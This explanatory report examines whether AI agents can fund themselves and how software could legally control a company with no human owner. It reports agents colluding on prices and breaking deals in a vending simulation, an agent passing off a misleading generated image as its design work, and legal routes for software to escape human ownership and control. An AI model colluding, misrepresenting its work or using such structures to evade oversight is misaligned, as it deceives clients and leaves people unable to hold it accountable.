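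In a competitive version of the test, three models ran rival machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, 11,182 dollars. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about 63,000 dollars a year in the version without competitors. Competition reduces everyone's profits, so the gap between the model and a skilled person may be smaller than these figures suggest.

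The result is still good evidence that a recent model can keep a simple business solvent for a long time if customers are guaranteed, but an agent on the open market has to find its own customers.

#### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that people paid for. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, worth more than 140,000 dollars altogether, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project is worth 200 dollars and took a professional about 11.5 hours, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good.

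When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Qu and colleagues cited this figure as evidence that agents were far from supporting themselves. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5, about six times as much. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the update to July 2026 and gives the figure as 16.1 percent.

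The update also includes a spending limit per project, which allows a rough comparison of income and costs. If clients paid in full for successful work and nothing for the rest, an agent's expected pay per project would be its success rate multiplied by the price. The table shows this expected pay at the median project price of 200 dollars and at the average price of about 583 dollars, which is higher because a few projects are expensive.

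| Model | Success rate | Spending limit (dollars) | Expected pay at 200 dollars | Expected pay at 583 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 150 | 32 | 92 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 50 | 17 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 50 | 13 | 37 |

At the median price, Fable 5 would have to spend less than 32 dollars per project to break even, about a fifth of its limit. Opus 4.8 would almost cover its costs at the average price, even if it spent its full 50-dollar limit on every project. The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that the agents would not reach them on too many projects. The actual costs were therefore lower, but it doesn't report by how much.

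Agents' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on jobs that had taken professionals longer. The evaluators thus found no sign that agents succeeded only on small jobs, which would have made the average price the wrong one to use. The best agents might therefore already be able to earn back their inference costs on work like this, if they received a steady stream of projects and clients paid for every success.

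The test conditions were more favourable than those freelancers face. Freelancers have to find clients, and one who disappoints five out of six will soon have a bad reputation. The agents in the test also had up to 24 hours for each project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and an expensive graphics processor when they needed one. A self-funding agent would have to rent all this itself.

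Agents are also bad at recognising whether their work is good enough to sell. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, itself an agent, that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to redesign a bathroom and make realistic pictures of its 3D model. It delivered a crude, misshapen model and an attractive picture, made with an image generator, that bore little resemblance to the model. Without human supervision, nobody would stop an agent from sending this to a client.

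### What agents report about themselves

There are many stories about agents that earn money on the open internet, but few include costs. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week, or about 10 cents a post. They also mention a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or about 168 dollars a week. At that cost, an agent that earned 200 dollars a week would make a small profit. But Qu and colleagues don't report what the blogging agent cost to run. One good week is also weak evidence that it could keep earning, particularly since sites tend to ban accounts that post in bulk.

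An agent called Sami ran into this problem. *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a post by samiopenlife written in the agent's voice, reports that Sami's only paid job in 79 days was building a bot for a client in the second week. A blogging site for programmers banned its account after about 30 days, and a Japanese site suspended another. A marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids, and a second marketplace produced no jobs.

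The 50 dollars cover about 2 percent of the reported spending. Sami had a budget of 30 dollars a day, so the spending figure may simply be that budget multiplied by 79 days, which comes to 2,370 dollars.

Nobody seems to have audited the account, and readers can't tell how much of it a person wrote or edited. Like Fortune Cat's article, it includes an appeal for money, here a collection of essays for 5 dollars, which gives both authors a reason to make the agent's situation sound desperate. The account is weak evidence of what other agents can earn, though bans and rejected bids are plausible obstacles for any agent that looks for work online.

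Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* presents Sami as a success. It reports that a Japanese research project gave six agents 600 dollars each with no further instructions, and only Sami survived. Judging by the name of Sami's blog, the project is probably OpenLife, the later work by Masumori, Doi and colleagues.

At 30 dollars a day, Sami's 600 dollars would last 20 days, and the 50 dollars from its one job would pay for less than two more. If Sami really spent 2,370 dollars in its first 79 days, somebody must have added at least 1,720. It may have found more work after that.

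## The zero-member company: how software could own itself under existing law

An agent that covered its running costs would still legally own nothing. Its money would belong to a person or company, as Andy Ayrey found when he looked into who was legally responsible for Truth Terminal's wallet. Shawn Bayern proposes moving everything into a company, letting the software direct it, and then removing its owners. He argues that some American states already allow this.

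### Companies that follow an agreement

A limited liability company (LLC) is formed when somebody files a short form with an American state. It is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Its owners are its *members*. If the company can't pay its debts, its creditors ordinarily have no claim on the members' money.

The *operating agreement* is the contract that sets the company's internal rules, such as who makes decisions, how members share profits, and how people join or leave. Organisers have great freedom in writing it. Bayern, in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, remarks that an LLC could have as complex a structure as the United States government, with two chambers, an executive and a separate group to settle disputes. The agreement is also usually private. More than twenty states base their LLC laws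 on a model, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (here, the uniform act), which requires only basic facts in the public filing, such as the company's name and address and the agent who receives legal papers.

An operating agreement can leave a decision to a computer. For instance, a firm may pay its owners by a formula so complicated that only a program works it out, and the agreement makes the result binding. Bayern extends this from one decision to all of them. A court must be able to establish what the program decided, but the program doesn't have to be intelligent. Bayern's *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021) argues that even a dog can control a company if the agreement specifies conditions that the dog can trigger. The agreement might provide that the company renews its lease if the dog eats from the left bowl on 1 March.

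### How the last member leaves

In 1986 the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back all its own shares and so has no owners. Bayern uses an LLC instead because the rules for corporations are stricter. The American model act for corporations lets shareholders agree to abolish the board of directors, but its list of permitted agreements does not include abolishing the shareholders, as Bayern notes in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016).

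Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the procedure in four steps. Suppose a programmer owns ten vending machines and the software that manages them:

1. She forms an LLC and is its only member.
2. She has the company adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as the software determines, within whatever limits the agreement sets.
3. She transfers the machines and her rights in the software to the company.
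4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The operating agreement stays in force. When the software orders crisps, the company buys them, and a supplier who isn't paid can sue the company. If nobody responds to the lawsuit, the court can rule for the supplier, so the software has to be able to hire a lawyer. Bayern suggests that the founder could instead retain one from the start, with authority only to defend the company. In his 2014 essay, he also proposed conditions that a state could attach to such companies: an annual fee, a digital address for legal papers, and payment of any court judgment before the company may carry on.

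The founder gives up the profits from her machines, which most owners would not want to do. But a donor might trust a program more than future trustees to award grants by fixed criteria. Customers hoping for lower prices might also fund a service that only has to cover its costs.

The first three steps are fairly safe. Single-member LLCs are common, and LLCs can own machines and software. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce, but Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer ones and that the founder can make her contract as precise as necessary. Most of the dispute is about the fourth step.

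### What the software gains

The software does not become a legal person. In his 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern concedes that a robot can't buy a house or hold title to one, but argues that it can get the same practical result by "inhabiting" an LLC. The deed names the LLC, and the software decides whether the LLC buys, lets or sells the house.

In the third step, the company became the owner of the software that directs it. If the company can lawfully continue without members, nobody else has title to either the company or the software, and the arrangement is self-owning in the legal sense.

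Through the company, the software can make contracts, own property, employ people and go to court. Bayern leaves aside constitutional rights such as free speech. If a state dissolves the company, the software loses these abilities once the company has settled its affairs and closed, even if the program still works. If a fire destroys the only copy of the software, the company still owns the machines, but nobody can decide what to do with them unless the agreement names a substitute.

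A careless founder might also keep a claim to the company's money. Under the uniform act, any distribution goes in equal shares to members and former members unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. As the only former member, the programmer would be entitled to everything the company paid out, including anything left after it closed and paid its debts. To give up this last claim, she would have to name another recipient in the agreement, such as a charity.

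### The ninety-day rule

Under the uniform act, a company dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Such gaps can arise in ordinary family businesses. Bayern gives the example of a couple whose LLC holds the family's assets. After the second parent dies, the children have thirty days to decide whether to become members, and the company has no owner until one of them does.

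The programmer needs the gap to last for ever, so she has to change the rule in her operating agreement. An agreement can change the uniform act's *default rules* but not its *mandatory rules*, which the act lists in one section. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company because of fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the ninety-day rule. By this reading, she could replace 90 days with 900 years or delete the rule.

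In 2014 Bayern conceded that the drafters might have left the ninety-day rule off the list by oversight. His 2019 essay cites better evidence, an official comment on the 2013 version of the act that describes all the grounds for dissolution in that section as default rules, except dissolution by a court or by the state's administration. The drafters therefore meant to let agreements change the ninety-day rule, though they may have been thinking of slow inheritances and not of companies that never have an owner again.

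#### New York, Delaware and Virginia

New York's act gives only uncertain support for a company with no members. Such a company dissolves, but the act allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement" for the last member's legal representative to continue it and bring in a new member. Bayern takes this to mean that the agreement can set any period, but the period is a deadline for finding a successor. A founder who set it at 500 years could argue that the deadline had not passed, but a court could answer that the exception doesn't cover a company set up never to have another member.

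Delaware's act has a similar exception, with a default period of 90 days for admitting a new member. The founder would have one more argument there, because the state's declared policy is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" in LLCs.

According to Bayern, Virginia provides the clearest example of a law that allows memberless companies. Its act lets people form an LLC without any members and sets no default limit on how long the company can remain without them. North Carolina once required "one or more initial members" but has removed those words. The uniform act also permits companies without members at formation, so that lawyers can set up "shelf" companies and keep them until a client needs one. These provisions show that a company can exist without members under American law. But a shelf company does no business until it gets a member, and Bayern acknowledges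 that this makes it different from a company run by software.

#### If the company dissolves anyway

Before a dissolved LLC ceases to exist, it has to finish its business, sell its assets and pay its debts. During this process, called winding up, it can still own property and go to court. Winding up can take years, and people who are not members can manage it. Bayern infers that software could manage it too.

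This would keep the vending machine business going only temporarily at most, because a company that keeps ordering crisps and opening new sites isn't winding up. Bayern, Burri and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), asking how far a company that is winding up could make new contracts and whether the law should limit how long winding up lasts.

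### Scherer's reading of the statutes

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argued in blog posts in 2017 and in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that the company can't survive the founder's withdrawal. Bayern quoted Scherer's arguments and answered them one by one in a 2019 essay.

New York's act defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons". Scherer concludes that a company ceases to be an LLC when its last member leaves. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the section on dissolution lets a company exist for a time without members. If the definition doesn't end the company on its first day without members, it can't be what ends it later. This answers the argument from the definition well, but the founder still has to deal with New York's rule about successors.

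Most LLC acts, including the uniform act, have no such definition. Scherer argues that in states that follow the uniform act, either members or managers must manage an LLC, so a company with neither is impossible. But the act defines a member-managed company as any company that is not manager-managed. Every LLC therefore falls into one of the two categories, even if it has no members, so being in either category doesn't imply that a company has members or managers.

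Scherer has also argued that an operating agreement can't change when a company must dissolve, because the uniform act doesn't expressly allow it to. Bayern answers that an agreement can change any rule the act doesn't list as mandatory. The official comment strongly supports Bayern.

Two of Scherer's other arguments are weaker. He takes the words "him or her", which New York's act uses for a manager, as a sign that the legislature wanted human beings in control. But companies have managed other companies in New York for decades, and other statutes use "his or her" for corporations. He also cites a 1934 New York decision that a dissolved corporation can no longer sue or be sued. The state's highest court reversed it the following year, and modern acts allow both.

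Bayern's argument is the stronger one in this exchange under the uniform act. It is weaker under New York law, which calls for someone to replace the last member.

### Would a court refuse the result?

A judge who accepted Bayern's reading of the text might still find the outcome absurd. Courts sometimes depart from a statute's literal meaning when it leads to a result no legislature could have wanted. Bayern thinks this worry underlies most of Scherer's arguments.

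Bayern replies with an example. A robot's LLC buys a house for 350,000 dollars. Eight months later, the house is worth 390,000 dollars and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company that owns it. He asks whether the seller would get the house back and also keep the 350,000 dollars if a court declared the company dissolved. He also asks what legal wrong the neighbours or the seller could claim to have suffered. He expects courts to be reluctant to undo a fair sale to enforce a formal rule about members.

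The example shows that the sale is probably safe, but the company may not be. A court could let the sale stand and still order the company to sell the house and close. Others might have better grounds than the neighbours to ask for this, such as an unpaid builder, or the founder's heirs if the agreement had left her a share of the proceeds. Bayern accepts that the state could also seek to dissolve the company, as it can with any LLC.

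He argues from history that company law has often come to accept structures that once looked improper. Lawyers long regarded single-owner companies as a loophole, but they are now common. Britain's highest court accepted one in *Salomon v Salomon* in 1897, although many people had believed that the Companies Act was not meant to allow it. But Salomon's company still had a person who benefited from it and could answer for it, and critics of the memberless company are troubled that it has no such person.

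Bayern's point about drawing lines is harder to answer. An LLC could have one member who has promised by contract never to interfere with the software. Everyone agrees that such a company is lawful, yet from day to day it would operate just like a company with no member. A court that banned only memberless companies would therefore achieve very little.

No court seems to have ruled on a memberless company run by software. Bayern's 2019 essay cites decisions on deadlock, dissolution and statutory definitions but none on this question, though a favourable ruling would have been his best evidence. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of 'Autonomous Organizations'* (2021), he said that such structures already work but conceded that in law "everything is subject to dispute". *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states had by then changed their company law to accommodate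 businesses run by code.

### Companies that own each other, and members without power

If a court insisted on members, the founder could provide some that would not interfere. In Bayern's first method, cross-ownership, the founder forms two LLCs and gives both an operating agreement that defers to the software. She has each company admit the other as a member, then withdraws from both. Each company still has one member, so the ninety-day period never begins.

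Corporate law has long guarded against a similar trick, in which directors entrench themselves by having one company hold another's shares. In Delaware, a corporation's shares carry no vote if they belong to another corporation it controls. LLC acts generally have no such rule, and A and B would not need to vote anyway, because the software makes the decisions. Together, the two companies are self-owning in the legal sense, since neither has an owner outside the pair. A hostile court might disregard the arrangement and treat them as one company without members. Bayern notes that the founder could make this harder by forming them in different states.

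The second method uses real members who have no practical power. Bayern imagines a company that pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members. Its operating agreement requires 990 of them to consent to any change, so eleven refusals can block one, and the founder pays twenty members to promise always to vote no. Four friends who want the software to be independent could get much the same result by requiring unanimity and promising each other not to interfere.

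The simplest arrangement, in which the founder stays on as the only member, is much less secure because, by default, a sole member can rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the money. The uniform act allows an agreement to require an outsider's approval for amendments, which would make this harder.

Members can ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, but courts rarely do. A New York appeals court held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company can't operate under its agreement to achieve the purpose it was formed for. A company formed to let software run vending machines can still achieve that purpose if the machines are working, even if its members are 1,000 strangers who can't agree on decisions.

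A company with powerless members has outside owners, so it doesn't legally own itself. It may still control itself, provided that nobody else has a copy of the keys and the members keep their promises.

Bayern adds that a founder could break the law by naming a member who doesn't exist. States often would not notice, because they don't ordinarily see operating agreements. A ban would therefore be hard to enforce, but a company that depends on a false filing has a weak claim to being lawful.

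### One permissive state is enough

The founder doesn't have to live or do business in the state where she forms the company. American courts follow the *internal affairs doctrine*, under which the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal organisation, including who its members are and what rights they have. The US Supreme Court described the doctrine in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* in 1982. So if Virginia law allows a company without members, a court in Ohio should accept it too.

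The company would normally have to register in Ohio before doing business there. Registering doesn't change its internal rules, and according to Bayern, the main penalty for not registering is that the company can't sue in Ohio's courts until it does. Ohio's laws on food safety, tax and injuries would apply to its vending machines whether or not it registers, because they don't concern the company's internal affairs.

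#### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepts Bayern's account of the law and is alarmed by it. He uses "algorithmic entity" to mean a legal entity with no human controllers. The company gives a program an identity, so it can do business with people who don't know they are dealing with a program. He expects such entities to do best in crime, because they are harder to catch than people and impossible to punish. One of his examples is a program that matches assassins with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies.

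LoPucki doubts that any one government could prevent companies from operating without human controllers. US states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and they compete for registration fees. If one state banned companies without human controllers, a founder could register in another, and existing companies could move their registration there. The first state would lose fees, but the companies could still operate in its territory because, under the internal affairs doctrine, a company's internal affairs are governed by the law of the state where it is registered.

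LoPucki is less convincing on how soon this could happen. An algorithmic entity has to earn its own income, and he suggested that researchers might already have solved that problem, because programs had beaten the best human players at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. But those games have fixed rules and no customers, and eight years later the best agent in the Remote Labor Index still failed on about five out of six freelance projects. LoPucki also wrote in *Algorithmic entities* (2018), a legal newspaper article, that legal scholars agreed that anyone could lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation, although Scherer had been publishing the opposite view for almost a year.

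In his 2019 essay, Bayern doesn't assess the overall dangers, but he argues that the law should respond to the harm a company does, not to its lack of members. People have used ordinary LLCs to hide who owns expensive flats in New York, and nobody concludes from this that LLCs are absurd. In his 2021 book, he jokes that buying homes would be an odd way for a hostile AI to conquer humanity. The joke doesn't address LoPucki's worry about the anonymity and access to commerce that a company provides, whatever it buys.

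Bayern's 2014 essay contains a better reply. An LLC protects its members from the company's debts but doesn't protect anyone from liability for their own wrongdoing. A designer who releases a dangerous program can therefore be liable for negligence even after leaving the company. Courts could also order the program's private keys seized. But both remedies depend on finding the designer or the machine, and LoPucki's main concern is that anonymous companies make this difficult.

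### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

LoPucki claims that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most kinds of entity in most countries. In a comparative study, Bayern and colleagues found much less room for this in three European countries, where the law usually requires a company to have a human being in some role.

The GmbH, the German counterpart of the LLC, needs at least one member when it is formed, but it can later lose its last one, for instance by inheriting its own shares. German lawyers have argued about the resulting *Keinmann-GmbH*, or "no-man company", since Max Hachenburg published an article on it in 1915. Hachenburg thought it could exist indefinitely. Others hold that any transaction that would create one is void. The prevailing view is that it can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves.

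One argument against a permanent no-man company is that nobody in it can make decisions. Bayern and colleagues reply that software could make them. But German law requires the managing director to be a natural person, so software could replace the owners, though not the director. If terra0's forest belonged to such a company, a human would still have to sign the logging contracts.

Swiss law is stricter about owners. Neither a stock corporation nor a GmbH can own all of its own shares, directly or through a subsidiary, which also rules out two companies that own each other. Both forms need at least one human director or managing officer, who might be personally liable for the software's decisions.

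A Swiss foundation looks more promising because it never has members. It consists of assets a founder has dedicated to a purpose. But it must have a board of trustees, the government requires at least three people on that board, and a public authority supervises the foundation permanently. It must also benefit someone, so one that existed only to keep a program running might not be allowed. A foundation could perhaps run the no1s1 cabin in Zürich as a service to the public, with software setting the prices, but the trustees would still be responsible for overseeing it.

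In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) does not. An LLP needs two members, which can both be companies, and they can agree that software will determine what the LLP does. The LLP then has no human members, though if its members are British companies, each must have a human director. The members must also still approve the accounts.

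Bayern and colleagues also consider a bolder version in which both members withdraw at once. If only one left, the other would become personally liable for the LLP's debts after running it alone for more than six months. If both left together, there would be nobody to hold liable, and no rule would close the LLP automatically. It would still be unlikely to last, because a creditor could ask a court to wind it up, and the registrar could strike it off once it stopped filing accounts, since it can't file them properly without members. Bayern and colleagues therefore expect the version that keeps its two members to work better. They knew of no court case on either version.

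## Company statutes, registrations and personhood bans since the proposal

Bayern based his memberless company on LLC statutes written for businesses run by people. Since 2021, several American states have passed laws for companies run partly by smart contracts. Wyoming's, the best known, leaves less room for a memberless company than the older LLC statutes do.

### Wyoming's DAO companies

The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* (2021) lets an LLC become a DAO by declaring itself one in the articles of organization that its founder files with the state. The articles must also give a public identifier, such as a blockchain address, for any smart contract used to run the company. Under the original rules, founders could choose between a DAO managed by its members and an "algorithmically managed" one. A smart contract managed the second type unless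 the articles or the operating agreement provided otherwise. If a smart contract conflicted with the articles, the contract usually prevailed.

A founder could therefore put a program in charge with the state's explicit approval, but the company still needed people. It had to have at least one member, though the act did not require that member to be human. Someone, not necessarily a member, had to sign and file the articles, and the company had to keep a registered agent in Wyoming to accept legal papers. An algorithmically managed DAO also had to use smart contracts that could be upgraded. Suzuki's agent would not have met this requirement, because he gave up the power to change its programs.

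A year later, the Wyoming Legislature's *An Act relating to corporations* (2022) made the rules stricter. A DAO now dissolves when all its members have withdrawn, or when it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can ask a court to dissolve it on these grounds, and the court must do so if it finds that they apply. According to the legislature's summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments*, the members now manage the DAO, either by themselves or together with the smart contracts, whereas previously a smart contract could manage it alone.

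If the programmer with the ten vending machines had chosen a Wyoming DAO, her withdrawal would have dissolved the company without the ninety-day gap that Bayern wanted to extend. Two DAOs that owned each other would still have members, but no human would control either. Even a human member who had promised never to interfere might not count as controlling the company, since the amendments don't define "control".

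Bayern could again argue, as he did about the ninety-day rule, that an operating agreement may change any rule the statute doesn't protect. That argument would be harder to make here because the legislature wrote the human-control requirement specifically for companies run partly by software and gave outsiders a way to enforce it.

A Wyoming DAO also dissolves if it approves no proposals and takes no action for a year. The vending machine company would avoid this as long as it kept ordering stock. A DAO set up around a Plantoid might not, because the Plantoid's contract does nothing until someone donates. If nobody donated for a year, the company could dissolve even though the contract could still accept money.

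These rules apply only to LLCs that choose to be DAOs, and the 2021 act expressly leaves the law for other LLCs unchanged. A founder who wants a company without members would therefore do better to form an ordinary LLC than a DAO LLC. CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* lists the supplement as in force in June 2026.

### Tennessee and Utah

Tennessee also lets an LLC organise as a DAO and use smart contracts to manage itself. At least one member must sign the articles, so the company can't start without members. But any person may form a DAO, and Tennessee law counts companies as persons. Once somebody has set up one company, programs that cast its votes could have it hire a lawyer and form a second. The first company could be the second's only member, so the second would have no human members of its own.

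However, casting votes does not make a program a member. Under Wyoming's default rule, a "person" becomes a member by acquiring an interest in the DAO. Software isn't a legal person, so a voting token in its wallet most likely belongs to whoever owns the software.

Utah created a separate legal entity for DAOs that doesn't have to be an LLC, so Bayern's arguments about gaps in the LLC acts don't automatically apply to it. In both states, someone still has to file papers to create the organisation, and a registered agent has to accept lawsuits on its behalf.

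### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware, where more than half of the largest American companies are incorporated, may go further and let an AI agent be a company's manager. John Nay, head of the legal technology firm Norm Ai, and Delaware Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez describe a proposed "artificial intelligence company" (AIC) in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026). The agent would run the company's daily affairs and log them. The company could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name.

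An AIC would not be self-owning in the legal sense, because it must have a single member, either a person or another entity, as its owner. The member must keep the company adequately capitalised and is liable for its debts only if the member fails to do so or uses the company for fraud or a willful violation of law. The company might not be self-funding either, since the member may have to put in more money whenever it makes losses.

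Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want to test the idea in a regulatory sandbox, a trial with special rules and official supervision. A committee that includes the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court would decide which companies to admit. An AIC would have to tell the people it deals with that it is a test entity and when the test ends. Officials could suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it. According to the law firm Fasken's *Delaware Takes Steps Towards The "AI Corporation"* (2026), a single test could generally last up to 24 months, and the act would expire after 36 months unless lawmakers extended it.

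The Delaware House of Representatives' June 2026 draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, is not law yet. It needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, and lawmakers are not expected to take it up before January 2027.

Most of the criticism concerns liability. Suppose an AIC has $20,000 of capital, which the committee considers adequate, and its agent causes $500,000 of damage. The victims could collect $20,000 from the company and perhaps nothing from its member. Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law at the University of Georgia, told WHYY in *'Not putting brakes on'* that the proposal has no overall plan for dealing with such harm. Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the state is trying to define where liability lies, not to shield anyone from it. In October, James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about the proposal,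 according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*.

An ordinary LLC already protects its members from the company's debts, so the AIC would add little protection for owners. Replacing a human manager with an AI makes a bigger difference. When a human manager carelessly injures somebody, the victim can usually sue the manager as well as the company. An AI manager has no money of its own to pay damages, so the victim would have to show that its designer or the company's member was at fault.

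### Did an AI agent form its own company?

On 1 May 2026, ClawBank, a firm that provides companies, bank accounts and wallets for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had set up an American company by itself. Manfred is named after the hero of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. The agent reportedly applied to the IRS for an employer identification number (EIN), which identifies a business for tax. It then opened a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Justice Conder, ClawBank's founder, calls the result a "zero-human company".

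BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) stresses that no human typed the answers into the IRS website. That may well be true, but filling in a form doesn't make someone the applicant, just as an accountant who completes a client's tax return doesn't become the taxpayer.

Accounts of who signed the founding documents conflict. Claw Times (2026) claims that the company belongs to the agent itself, but also writes that American law lets an agent incorporate a company if a human co-signs the initial filing. Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* (2026) advertises that the agent needed "no human signature", but also states that Conder signed as the company's legal guarantor. Neither is a strong source. The more careful reports are Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian*, which attributes the story to ClawBank and to CoinDesk's reporting,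 and Griffin's (2026) *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, which cites ClawBank for the claim that Manfred was first. Conder told CoinDesk only that it was the first case "to the company's knowledge".

ClawBank's claim that the agent formed the company on its own is therefore unconfirmed. Another of Conder's firms is in Kent, Ohio. If Manfred's company was registered in Ohio too, it was subject to the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 1706.16 Articles of organization* (2021), which required "one or more persons" to execute the articles and a statutory agent to sign an acceptance. The code defines the organizer as the person who executes the articles. Manfred could have submitted the form, but American law generally treats what a program does in a transaction as the act of whoever uses it, so the legal organizer was most likely Conder or one of his firms.

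Manfred can't be a member of the company for the same reason. The member is probably Conder, a firm of his or someone else he chose. The company could in theory have no members, as Bayern proposed, but ClawBank would probably have advertised that.

ClawBank later announced that two of its incorporated agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. Conder had given them a single goal, to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. Legally, the parties to such a contract are the two companies, but if the same person owned both, he was in effect both buyer and seller.

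#### Services that name the human owner

Similar services are more open about the people involved. ClawHub, a site that distributes add-ons for AI agents, describes one called Clawprint that registers Wyoming DAO companies for agents. Each company needs a human "sponsor", who is its legal owner, passes the identity check, and must be a US citizen or resident with a Social Security number. The operating agreement delegates authority to the agent. ClawHub flagged the add-on for suspicious patterns, so Clawprint may not be safe to trust with a Social Security number. Its legal model does, however, fit Wyoming's requirement of human control.

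The banking service Meow takes a similar approach. Its *Form Your LLC in Claude* describes how an AI model files the papers for a Delaware LLC and applies for its EIN after the human owner enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* says this identity check requires a human "by design, not by limitation".

Another Meow article, *The One-Prompt Business*, states that fully automated company formation "doesn't exist yet" and that agents can do about 80 percent of the mental work. Meow presumably wrote this before it began offering the filing itself.

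### What tax offices and banks ask for

A company can be validly formed and still be unable to get a tax number or a bank account. An application for an EIN must name a *responsible party*, someone who ultimately controls the company. Since 2019, the IRS has required this to be an individual with their own taxpayer number, unless the applicant is a government body. If ClawBank's account of the EIN is right, Manfred's application must therefore name a person. That person is probably Conder, though ClawBank could have named someone else.

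This rule would also be a problem for the programmer with the vending machines. She could name herself as the responsible party when she applied for the EIN, but a company must report any change within 60 days, and hers would have nobody to name after she withdrew. It couldn't name a lawyer who only defends it in court, because that lawyer doesn't control it and the IRS doesn't accept stand-ins.

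Tax law also classifies LLCs by their number of owners. By default, the IRS ignores an LLC with one owner and taxes the owner directly, and it treats an LLC with several owners as a partnership. It has no default category for an LLC with no owners, so the founder would probably have to choose corporate taxation before leaving.

A federal rule requires banks to identify every individual who owns at least 25 percent of a company that opens an account, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Some banks ask for more. Chase asks for the name, address, date of birth, tax number and citizenship of everyone who owns 10 percent or more, according to its *You can open your LLC account online*.

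A memberless company could truthfully report that it has no owners, but it would also have to name an individual who runs it, and a program doesn't count as an individual. Two companies that own each other would have the same problem, because no human being owns or runs either of them. The founder could open a bank account while she was still a member. But if the bank later learned that she had left, it could ask who had replaced her and close the account if it got no answer.

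The bank can close Manfred's account, and the human who passed the identity check probably can too. ClawBank may also be able to if it manages the account on the agent's behalf. If Manfred holds the only key to its wallet, none of them could close the wallet, but they could still cut Manfred off from the dollars in the bank.

Government registers of company owners are less of an obstacle. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 was meant to make most small American companies report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a memberless Virginia LLC would not have to file. It could also avoid banks by trading only in cryptocurrency, if its suppliers accepted that, but it would still owe taxes.

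### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, natural features and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI.

Neither ban is likely to stop Bayern's arrangement, in which only the company is a legal person. An Idaho court that let the company sue a supplier would be recognising an LLC, as courts there routinely do. A judge could decide that the company was only a disguise for the software and apply the ban to it, but the wording doesn't require this. Utah also recognises DAOs as legal entities, and its legislature evidently saw no contradiction between that and the ban.

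Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, is broader. It would deny AI systems legal personhood and bar them from owning or controlling property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. In 2026, Rentier Digital described the state's ban as still in preparation.

If the bill passed, an Ohio operating agreement that appointed a program as manager would clearly conflict with it. Bayern's agreement could instead give the program no position and require the company to order whatever the program's output lists, much as a firm might tie its prices to a published index. A court might then have to decide whether a program that makes every decision is effectively a manager. The ban on controlling property would be harder to avoid, since the arrangement is meant to let the program control the company's property.

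Under the internal affairs doctrine, a founder might escape the ban on AI managers by forming the company in another state. This would help less against a ban on AI controlling property, because Ohio could argue that a rule about vending machines on Ohio platforms isn't an internal affair of a Virginia company.

Delaware's restriction is narrower. Since April 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the state has barred nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding licences as doctors or nurses. A company run by software could still own a clinic if other health laws allowed it and the company employed licensed people to treat the patients.

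## What precariousness means in theories of agency

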